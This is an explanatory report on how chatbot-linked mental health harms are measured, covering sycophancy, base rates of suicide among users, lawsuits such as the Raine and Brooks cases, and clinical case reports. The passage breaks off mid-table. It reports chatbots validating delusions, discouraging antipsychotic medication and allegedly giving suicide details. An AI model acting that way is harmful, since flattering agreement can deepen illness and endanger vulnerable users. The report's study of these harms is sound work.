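# Measuring mental health harms linked to chatbot use, and the limits of benchmark evidence

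## What counts as a chatbot-linked harm and what measuring it takes

Chatbots are programs that converse using large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude help people write, plan and look things up. Others are designed for companionship or mental health support. People talk about their troubles with both kinds. One in three people have used a chatbot for emotional support, broadly defined, according to John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. His figure appears in *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, the National Academy of Medicine's account of an expert panel held in January 2026.

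Evidence about the effects of these conversations is mixed. Researchers at the RAND Corporation asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions about suicide and found that all three generally declined to answer the most dangerous ones but were inconsistent on less extreme ones. On 26 August 2025, the day the study came out, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). By November OpenAI faced seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions, including some people with no earlier mental illness (Fortune, 2025). Members of the January panel thought ChatGPT and Gemini were good at pointing people in distress to help, but they also thought chatbots were probably harming some users, though nobody could say how many.

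### The harms

The gravest harms are suicidal thoughts and acts, which range from a passing wish to be dead to plans, attempts and death by suicide. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its symptoms include hallucinations, disorganised thinking and delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood in which a person sleeps little, talks fast and takes risks. It can also bring delusions, often grandiose ones. Emotional dependence is an attachment to a chatbot so strong that the user suffers without it or neglects human relationships. Disordered eating covers harmful habits and preoccupations involving food, weight and body shape, whether or not they amount to a diagnosable illness.

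Some harms build up more slowly. A user may lose sleep to late-night conversations, drop ordinary activities or stop seeing friends. The panel's clinicians listed the same changes as warning signs of a crisis, so lost sleep can be a harm in itself, an early symptom of a crisis or a cause of one. Torous complained that researchers concentrate on suicide and have no agreed list of the lesser harms and no way to measure them.

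*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. Of these, 36 dealt mainly with dependence on chatbots. The smallest of the review's five groups, on psychosis, had only seven articles and consisted largely of hypotheses.

The press and many researchers call the psychotic cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use the phrase as a descriptive label and disclaim any causal meaning. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, point out that even as a description it is imprecise, because the reported cases consist mostly of delusions, with far fewer hallucinations or signs of disordered thought. A review of young people's use, *Generative Artificial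 Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, gives the usual working definition: psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen "in temporal association with AI use". Because this definition relies only on timing, almost every first episode of psychosis in a young adult will meet it as chatbot use becomes nearly universal, whatever caused the episode.

The fact that a delusion is about a chatbot does little to prove that the chatbot caused it. People with psychosis have incorporated the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, and earlier examples include satellites and websites. Chatbots may differ from these earlier technologies because they reply to the user.

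In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that chatting with one feels so much like talking to a person that users easily forget it isn't, and that not knowing how it works leaves room for paranoid speculation. He had no cases then and, by his own account in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, was going on a gut feeling after trying the programs himself. Letters from users and their relatives followed, then press reports, and he returned to the subject in the editorial *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (Østergaard, 2025). He is now "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but adds that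 his personal opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. He asks for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and experiments on volunteers, which would show what such episodes look like and how they might arise, but not how often they happen.

### Sycophancy

The mechanism most writers suspect is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of the facts. It comes largely from training. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers refine it using people's ratings of its replies, which makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the model learns to agree, even though nobody intended this. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for users' well-being, locates the danger in the shift from comforting users to endorsing what they believe. Suppose a frightened user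 writes that the neighbours are signalling to each other with their porch lights. A reply can take the fear seriously and still suggest that the lights are on timers, but a sycophantic reply would agree that the neighbours are signalling.

A grader can miss such replies. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, 1,658 responses (18.78% of the total) were graded as passing but scored high on a separate sycophancy scale.

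In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether agreement alone can lead a sane person into a false belief. Their simulated user starts by giving a claim even odds of being true. In each round, the user voices an opinion that leans the same way as their current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, making it up if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

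With these numbers, each report multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, so the user must receive twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones to become 99% sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became that sure. The rate was significantly higher when the chatbot was sycophantic in one reply out of ten. When it was sycophantic every time, half of all users became convinced of the falsehood, because early leanings reinforced themselves. Barring the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, since a selection of true facts can also mislead. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped only partly.

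The model makes the mechanism credible, but it cannot show how common the result is among real users, because its settings are arbitrary and its user hears only from the chatbot. Real people usually have colleagues, family and a night's sleep between conversations, though the cases that worry clinicians often involve people who have lost these.

### Unsafe replies, worsening users and causes

A claim that a chatbot harmed someone involves three questions: whether the chatbot produced something unsafe, whether the user got worse, and whether the chatbot's replies made the user worse. Diel and colleagues distinguish safety failures in a chatbot's output from harms to its users. Either can occur without the other. A user may read a dangerously flattering reply, find it silly and close the window. Another may get careful replies and a helpline number every time, but still deteriorate because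 an illness is progressing.

Chatbot use can also contribute to harm without any unsafe reply. For example, a person might talk to a chatbot until four in the morning for three weeks and become manic from lack of sleep, even though no grader would mark any of the replies as unsafe.

A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, and medical notes, if they exist, can show when the user began to deteriorate. Neither can show whether the chatbot caused the deterioration, because that requires knowing how the same person would have fared over the same weeks without the chatbot. For one person, the answer is always partly guesswork. For large groups, researchers can estimate the effect by comparing users with similar people who used a chatbot less or not at all, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how similar the groups really were.

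### Turning cases into rates

A count of cases means little without a *denominator*, the number of people or conversations the cases came from. Twenty psychotic episodes would be one per 500 people on a companion app with 10,000 users, but one per tens of millions among ChatGPT's weekly users. The count and the denominator also have to come from the same set of people or conversations. *The Granularity Gap* applies the 18.78% rate from its test responses to the traffic of models with hundreds of millions of users, and estimates tens of millions of harmful interactions a day. But that rate was measured on the audit's own prompts, and real users mostly ask about other things, such as recipes and spreadsheets.

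*Incidence* is the rate at which new cases arise, such as suicides per 100,000 people per year. *Prevalence* is the share of people who have a condition at a given time or during a given period. For example, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, according to National Alliance on Mental Illness figures cited by Platformer. OpenAI's published estimates of how many weekly users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning resemble prevalence figures, so they cannot be used to distinguish people who became ill while using ChatGPT from people who were already ill when they started.

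Even if heavy users turn out to be ill more often than light users, the difference could be due to *confounding*, in which a third factor produces both the heavy use and the illness. For example, a bereaved woman who cannot sleep may spend those hours talking to a chatbot, and the lack of sleep may itself trigger psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a patient whose delusions followed long chatbot sessions, sleep deprivation and prescription stimulant use. Nobody can determine from the chat log how much each factor contributed.

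*Reverse causation* could also explain a link between heavy chatbot use and mental illness. A man entering a manic episode might be full of ideas, need little sleep and send a chatbot 400 messages in a night. His records would show heavy use shortly before his admission to hospital, even though the illness caused the use. The review of adolescent use gives this explanation some support, citing evidence that people at raised risk of psychosis are more prone to problematic use of digital media in general. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that illness drives the use and the use then worsens the illness. That worsening would still be a harm, but a simple before-and-after comparison would get its size wrong.

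*Ascertainment bias* arises when some cases are more likely than others to be noticed. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask patients with new psychosis about chatbots. If hospitals follow this sensible advice, recorded cases will rise even when nothing else has changed. The bias can also hide cases, as when a death isn't linked to a chatbot because the family never looked at the conversations on the person's laptop.

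### How many deaths chance alone would produce

The denominator matters most for suicide, because so many people now use chatbots that many deaths among users would occur even if chatbots had no effect at all. The World Health Organization's latest estimate, for 2021, is 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, as UN News (2025) reported. The WHO still cites its 2021 estimates in WHO's *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026*. In October 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If they died by suicide at the world rate, the expected number of deaths would be

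800,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 71,000 a year,

or nearly 1,400 a week. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a newer figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, which raises the expected number to about 107,000 a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did a similar sum in an interview that Fortune (2025) reported. He took 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, supposed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, and got 1,500.

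The estimate is rough, and its errors don't all bias it the same way. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the 8.9 as an age-standardised rate, which statisticians adjust to a standard mix of ages so that they can compare places and years. ChatGPT's users have a different mix, with few small children, who almost never die by suicide but count in the world's population. Leaving out everyone under 15, about a quarter of humanity, raises the world rate to roughly 12 per 100,000 and the expected deaths among 800 million users to nearly 100,000. Adult users also skew young. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that people under 26 sent nearly half of all adults' messages. Use was growing fastest in poorer countries, and suicide rates vary considerably by region, with Africa's at 11.5.

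The user count may also be too high, which would inflate the expected number of deaths. OpenAI has counted logins and browser cookies, so one person with two accounts can appear twice, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Nobody outside the company knows whether people at risk of suicide use ChatGPT more than others do, because they are lonely and it is always available, or less, because they are too unwell. Most of the 71,000 may never have mentioned their distress to ChatGPT, but some surely would have, and their families would find those conversations afterwards.

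So a death that follows a conversation with a chatbot doesn't by itself show that chatbots are dangerous, since such deaths would occur even if they were harmless. The expected total of 71,000 doesn't rule out that a chatbot contributed to a particular death, and a transcript may contain indefensible replies whatever their effect. Across the population, the quantity to measure is excess harm, meaning the deaths, episodes or attempts beyond those that would have happened anyway. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 5%, the excess would be about 3,600 deaths a year, which would be a catastrophe. But a comparison of overall totals couldn't detect an effect of that size, because the expected total changes by more than 20,000 depending on whether children under 15 are counted.

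The excess could also be negative. The January panel thought chatbots unreliable in a crisis, but it credited ChatGPT and Gemini with quickly pointing people in distress to mental health resources, and some of those people may be alive because of it. Altman raised the same possibility when he said of users who had died that the company "probably didn't save their lives". Prevented deaths are harder to find than deaths because they don't lead to lawsuits or case reports. A full account has to estimate deaths caused and deaths prevented separately. If chatbot use led to 3,000 suicides in a year and averted 3,000 others, the total would not change, but a safer design might still have prevented the 3,000 that occurred.

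## Cases reported in lawsuits and the press

Most of what the public knows about chatbot-linked harm comes from individual cases that families and users have described to courts and journalists. Four of the best known drew wide attention in August 2025. Three ended in deaths, and in the fourth, the user recovered from a delusion.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. His parents' lawyers give their account of what followed in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. By late autumn Adam was writing to the chatbot about anxiety and a sense that life had no meaning, and in December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. By March 2025 he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning. That spring he told it about several suicide attempts. He died on 11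 April, aged 16.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son Adam detailed information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note. Their lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates how likely a message is to contain self-harm content, flagged 377 messages. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. The last photograph Adam sent, which the family says showed his preparations, scored 0%.

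The counts show an escalation, but some are ambiguous. A reply that gives a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide, and the lawyers don't separate those replies from the rest of the 1,275. They present the moderation scores as output from OpenAI's systems during the conversations. But any developer can run OpenAI's moderation tool on a saved transcript, so only the company's records could confirm what its systems flagged at the time.

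OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), its lawyers denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. They also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of finding fault with everyone else, including Adam.

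Little of this conflicts with the complaint. The Raines' lawyers quote Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT answered some of his most explicit messages by gently suggesting that he seek help, but object that it then continued the conversation. Both sides may be describing the same transcript accurately. If each of the hundred or so referrals answered a different one of the 377 flagged messages, about a quarter of those messages received a referral, but nobody outside the case can match the referrals to the messages. The two sides mainly disagree about how much the referrals mattered alongside ChatGPT's other replies, and whether any of these responses changed what happened to Adam.

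The Raines also blame OpenAI's design decisions. They say that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care". Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits the family's theory, but it would fit equally well if worsening distress had led Adam to use the chatbot more.

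### Sophie Rottenberg, Stein-Erik Soelberg and Allan Brooks

The other three cases resemble Adam's mainly in how long the conversations went on.

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about her in a New York Times essay that August. Five months after the death, the family discovered that Sophie had spent months confiding in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. The chatbot urged her to get professional help. She also had a human therapist, but hid her suicidal thoughts from them. Reiley objects that the chatbot helped Sophie rework her final note and made it easier for her to conceal how ill she was, since a human therapist who heard the same things might have had to act on them. She does not accuse the chatbot of killing her daughter. A grader who scored the chatbot's replies one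 at a time would probably have passed most of them.

According to police accounts reported by Fortune (2025), Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 at the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. Soelberg's estate has sued separately. Its lawyers, Hagens Berman, say that he spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT in the months before the deaths and that it repeatedly affirmed his delusions. They also link those delusions to his mental illness, so even by their account the chatbot worsened an existing illness rather than causing one.

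Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over three weeks in May 2025. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it answered that it was. He stopped believing this after he described the discovery to Gemini, which answered that it was very unlikely to be true. He gave the ChatGPT transcript to The New York Times, which reported that he had no history of mental illness. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI.

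### The lawsuits

That month, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project sued OpenAI on behalf of seven people, including Brooks. Fortune reported that six were adults, one was a teenager, and four of the seven had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, too early and despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

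By February 2026, twelve such cases were pending in four California counties, including those brought by the Raines, Brooks and Adams's estate. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate the cases, which puts one judge in charge of evidence and motions for all twelve. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. Murphy paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over and barred new motions about evidence until then.

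The group has since nearly tripled. On 1 December 2026 it included 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That family, the Habibs, lost their 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. They allege that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The new plaintiffs also include a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot drew him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

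The main legal question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so this law doesn't apply. If the court agrees, the product liability claims could fail before a jury hears what happened to the users, although the negligence claims might survive.

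OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss a suit by Soelberg's estate because the family had already sued in state court over the same deaths. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI's argument was about duplicate litigation, so its rejection is not evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to Soelberg.

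Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight October complaints. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, which a state might prove without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. So far, the cases have produced many allegations and some procedural rulings, but no public trial of the facts.

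### Collections of cases

Several researchers have looked at the cases together. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon searched Google News for stories about specific people whose mental health had deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. They screened the first 100 results for each query and kept 71 articles in English or French, which described 36 separate cases. They were studying how the press reports such events and did not try to verify them.

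Suicide was the most common outcome, at 35 of 61 (57%). The abstract calls these 61 "cases", but the review found only 36 cases, so the figure must count articles. A death covered by ten newspapers counts ten times as much as a death covered by one. The same problem affects the review's comparison by age, in which 19 of 21 reports about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults, because the 19 reports might concern 19 different teenagers or only a few.

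The articles were published between mid-September 2025 and mid-January 2026, although the search went back to November 2022. The review therefore missed the original coverage of all four cases described above. Of the 61 articles, 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots, and one drew on police or medical documents.

*Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers*, published in Psychiatric Times in 2025, covers a wider range of programs. ("Iatrogenic" describes harm that comes from treatment.) Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the fourth edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, and Luciana Ramos searched academic databases and news coverage from November 2024 to July 2025. They found reports of harm involving 27 chatbots, with outcomes that included self-harm, psychosis and eating disorders. That total is the number of programs, not people, so ChatGPT, with its hundreds of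 millions of users, counts the same as an obscure wellness app with a single complaint against it. The review does show that such reports extend well beyond one company.

A third collection came from people who wanted to report harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group, gathered through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Clinicians read each account and judged that 102 described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the belief. Four accounts, all second-hand, described a death by suicide.

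Deaths make up 2% of the support group's reports but more than half of the newspaper articles. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk to chatbot users. The difference is largely due to ascertainment bias, because newspapers are more likely to cover deaths, while living users can report their own cases through the group's website form.

Social isolation was also 54 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts than in first-hand ones. Relatives may see isolation that the user doesn't notice, or they may write in only about the worst cases. Earlier psychiatric diagnoses appeared in 55% of first-hand accounts and 9% of second-hand ones, but the form for relatives had no question about diagnoses, so the overall figure of 32% is probably too low. The clinicians found the accounts hard to interpret. Pairs of raters agreed on whether a report described delusions only 71% of the time before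 a third rater settled their differences.

### Why the facts are hard to check

In chatbot cases, unlike most disputed harms, a word-for-word record of the conversations usually exists, but it can be hard to obtain. The company has a copy on its servers, and users can download their own. After a death, relatives depend on a phone or laptop they can unlock, or on the company or a court. The Raines found their son's conversations by searching his devices. In the Habib case, Lebanese investigators examined the boy's devices, and the family says it went three months without information.

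Anyone who has a chat log can choose which parts to quote. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the Raines' original complaint used selected portions of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is also selective. With thousands of chats available, either side can quote accurately and at length to support its case. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, it added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide what to make public.

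The Raines' complaint gives two dates for the exchange in which ChatGPT allegedly offered to help with a note. One passage places it five days before Adam's death, and another places it the day before. That is a large difference when reconstructing his final week, and a timestamp would resolve it.

Transcripts can leave out information that investigators need. A download won't include conversations the user had already deleted, and the text of a conversation may not show everything the model was responding to. ChatGPT has a memory feature that saves details from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. Edelson PC says that OpenAI turned it on by default and that Adam left it on. An investigator who types the same messages into a new account would lack those saved details and may get quite different replies.

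The model also changes, sometimes without a change of name. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues could date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. They note that OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, but add that the cluster may simply reflect growing use. The update does not fit the dates of the famous cases. OpenAI released it on 25 April, two weeks after Adam Raine died and more than two months after Sophie Rottenberg did, and withdrew it within days, before Brooks's three weeks in May. If sycophancy contributed to those cases, it was already present in the ordinary versions of the model.

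Court papers are weaker evidence than their detail suggests. A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs hope to prove, and their lawyers usually write it before the other side has handed over its evidence. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point holds for nearly any lawsuit, and for a defendant's answer as well. If the parties settle, the rest of the evidence may never become public.

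Medical history is even harder to obtain. Doctors can't discuss a patient with reporters, and families may not know about an earlier diagnosis or a change in medication, or may not want to make it public. OpenAI's claim about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts reportedly rests on what he told the chatbot. Relatives' memories also change once they know the outcome. A parent who reads hundreds of pages of a child's despairing messages will see the child's quietness one winter differently, and may attribute more or less of it to the chatbot than they would have at the time.

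Finally, the same case can appear in several sources. The deaths of Soelberg and his mother have led to one police investigation, two lawsuits and many articles. A single news agency report can also appear in several outlets. The Insurance Journal story about OpenAI's answer to the Raines matches the opening of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) word for word. The number of new lawsuits can be uncertain too. Bernard and Hendrix counted four private suits from Tech Justice Law and its partners on 14 October 2026, while Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three. Because the Human Line Project removed identifying details before sharing its 185 reports, the researchers cannot tell how many concern people who also appear in news stories or court cases.

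### What would verify a case

Verifying a case would take four kinds of evidence. A complete export of the conversations would show what the user and the chatbot wrote, including the parts that neither side quotes. Account data from the company would add the time of each message, the model version, the contents of the memory feature and any safety flags, and might reveal deletions. Witnesses with no stake in a lawsuit could describe how the person was sleeping, working and behaving during the weeks of the conversations. Medical records would show whether symptoms began before the heavy use, and whether there were other changes, such as a new drug or a missed prescription.

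None of the four cases has all of this in public.

| Case | Conversations | Account data | Witnesses | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | With the court, at least partly under seal | Usage figures and flags in the family's complaint; no independent check | His family, who are suing | None public |
| Sophie Rottenberg | With her family; excerpts in her mother's essay | None public | Her mother, who learned of the chats after the death | None public |
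| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Partly public, in videos he posted online | None public | Police, for the deaths themselves | None public |
| Allan Brooks | With The New York Times, which analysed the transcript | None public | Friends he told at the time | None public |

Brooks's conversations are the best documented because he was alive to share them and wanted people to read them. Reporters could follow the delusion from his first question about mathematics to its collapse without relying on excerpts from either side's lawyers. The Raine case could eventually be better documented, since a court can order both the company and the family to produce their records. Whether the public sees those records depends on what the judge unseals and whether the case reaches trial.

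## Clinical case reports and donated chat logs

None of the four public cases comes with medical records, but doctors who publish case reports can supply them. A case report is a clinician's account of a single patient, usually written because the case is new or unusual. The clinician has examined the patient, knows which drugs they were taking and can ask the family what happened first. Four reports published between late 2025 and June 2026 describe people whose psychosis involved a chatbot. In at least two of them, the doctors also read the chatbot's messages.

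### Four patients

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describe a 26-year-old woman they call Ms. A. She worked in medicine, understood how language models work and had never been psychotic or manic. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder, and took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. After being on call left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit", she started using GPT-4o for routine tasks and to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night pressing the chatbot for information about him.

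ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that nobody could download his whole consciousness. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As she became convinced that she could reach him, it told her, "You're not crazy." Several hours later, doctors admitted her to a psychiatric hospital. She was agitated, spoke rapidly and believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. The doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics before one worked. She went home after seven days, free of delusions.

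Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5 and was, she found, "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered in three days on the same antipsychotic. Pierre and colleagues read her logs and concluded that ChatGPT helped to form her first delusions, but that the second episode arose largely without its encouragement.

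*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin (the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event in England. Over six nights he slept about five hours in total. He talked to ChatGPT at length and came to believe that a spiritual awakening had perfected his brain. After a week, his partner and a friend took him to an emergency department.

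He gave his doctors the transcript of a conversation that began after he took the drugs and continued until he was waiting for detention in hospital. Some of ChatGPT's advice was sensible, such as to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it mostly agreed with him. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that others could mistake his awakening for a crisis. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused it and told them that the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

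Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he accepted olanzapine, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks, then spent six more in a private hospital, where his mood was still raised at first. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his mania, and the chatbot one of several factors that affected his behaviour, treatment and decline.

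His refusal of olanzapine is the clearest sign that the chatbot affected his care, because he gave its advice as a reason at the time. But people in a manic state often refuse medication, and he refused olanzapine again at the private hospital, weeks after his care plan had ruled out using ChatGPT.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) also describes a case in which treatment is the main issue. The patient was a 19-year-old man in a programme for people with a first episode of psychosis. He believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. After six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone, he had barely improved and was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. A peer-support worker found that Noah had repeatedly endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and had encouraged him to skip doses.

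The doctors switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a pill. They explained how chatbots work and agreed with him that he would use them only briefly and under supervision, and rely more on an in-person support group. His delusions weakened over about three months.

This man was psychotic before his heavy chatbot use began, so the chatbot can't have started the illness. The claim that it undermined his treatment is more plausible, since an antipsychotic can't work if the patient doesn't take it. But the doctors changed his medication, chatbot use and social support at the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped. They call their account a vignette and don't mention reading the conversations. Their plan included deleting his chat history, which made sense as treatment but removed the best evidence of what Noah had written.

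*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a fourth patient, a 13-year-old girl who developed mania with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages on her phone, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to it, and the lost sleep may have contributed more to her mania than anything the chatbot wrote. She also had a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, and she drank highly caffeinated energy drinks. Two months later she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which can cause mania without any chatbot use.

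Reviews can make this literature look bigger than it is. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 clinical cases, but the 35 are publications, including the press review by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, a survey of Chinese students and conceptual articles with no patients. One entry, which the table labels a "case-based clinical report", concerns a 56-year-old man whose persecutory delusions preceded a homicide and suicide. Those details match Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose case is known from police accounts, lawsuits and the press.

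### Judging cause in one patient

Doctors face a similar problem when deciding whether a new drug made a patient ill. They check whether the illness began after the first dose, whether anything else could explain it, and whether larger doses made it worse. They also look at what happened when the patient stopped the drug (a *dechallenge*) or took it again (a *rechallenge*).

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden works with the World Health Organization to collect reports of drug side effects, and sorts them by how likely it is that the drug was the cause. A link is "probable" if the timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely and the patient improved in a plausible way after stopping the drug. It is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but another illness or drug could also explain the reaction. It is "unlikely" if the timing makes a connection improbable and other explanations are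 plausible. Reports with too little information go into two further categories.

Ms. A's first episode counts as "possible", because lost sleep, the stimulant or an underlying mood disorder could also explain it. UMC reserves "certain" for events that are distinctive in themselves, such as a severe allergic reaction straight after a second dose of a drug. Psychosis has many causes, so under UMC's rules a case like hers could never rate as "certain", even with a clear relapse on re-exposure.

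The Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in 1981, assigns points to the same considerations. LiverTox, the US National Institutes of Health's reference on drug-induced liver injury, lists the scale's ten questions with scoring instructions. Ms. A's scores, with ChatGPT treated as the suspected drug, are as follows.

| Question | Ms. A | Points |
|---|---|---|
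| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports? | No, hers was among the first | 0 |
| 2. Did the event follow the exposure? | Yes, within about two days | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | Yes, but with antipsychotics and without the stimulant | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the exposure resumed? | Yes, but after lost sleep and changes to all her drugs | 0 |
| 5. Could other causes alone explain it? | Yes: lost sleep, the stimulant or bipolar disorder | −1 |
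| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | Nobody tested this | 0 |
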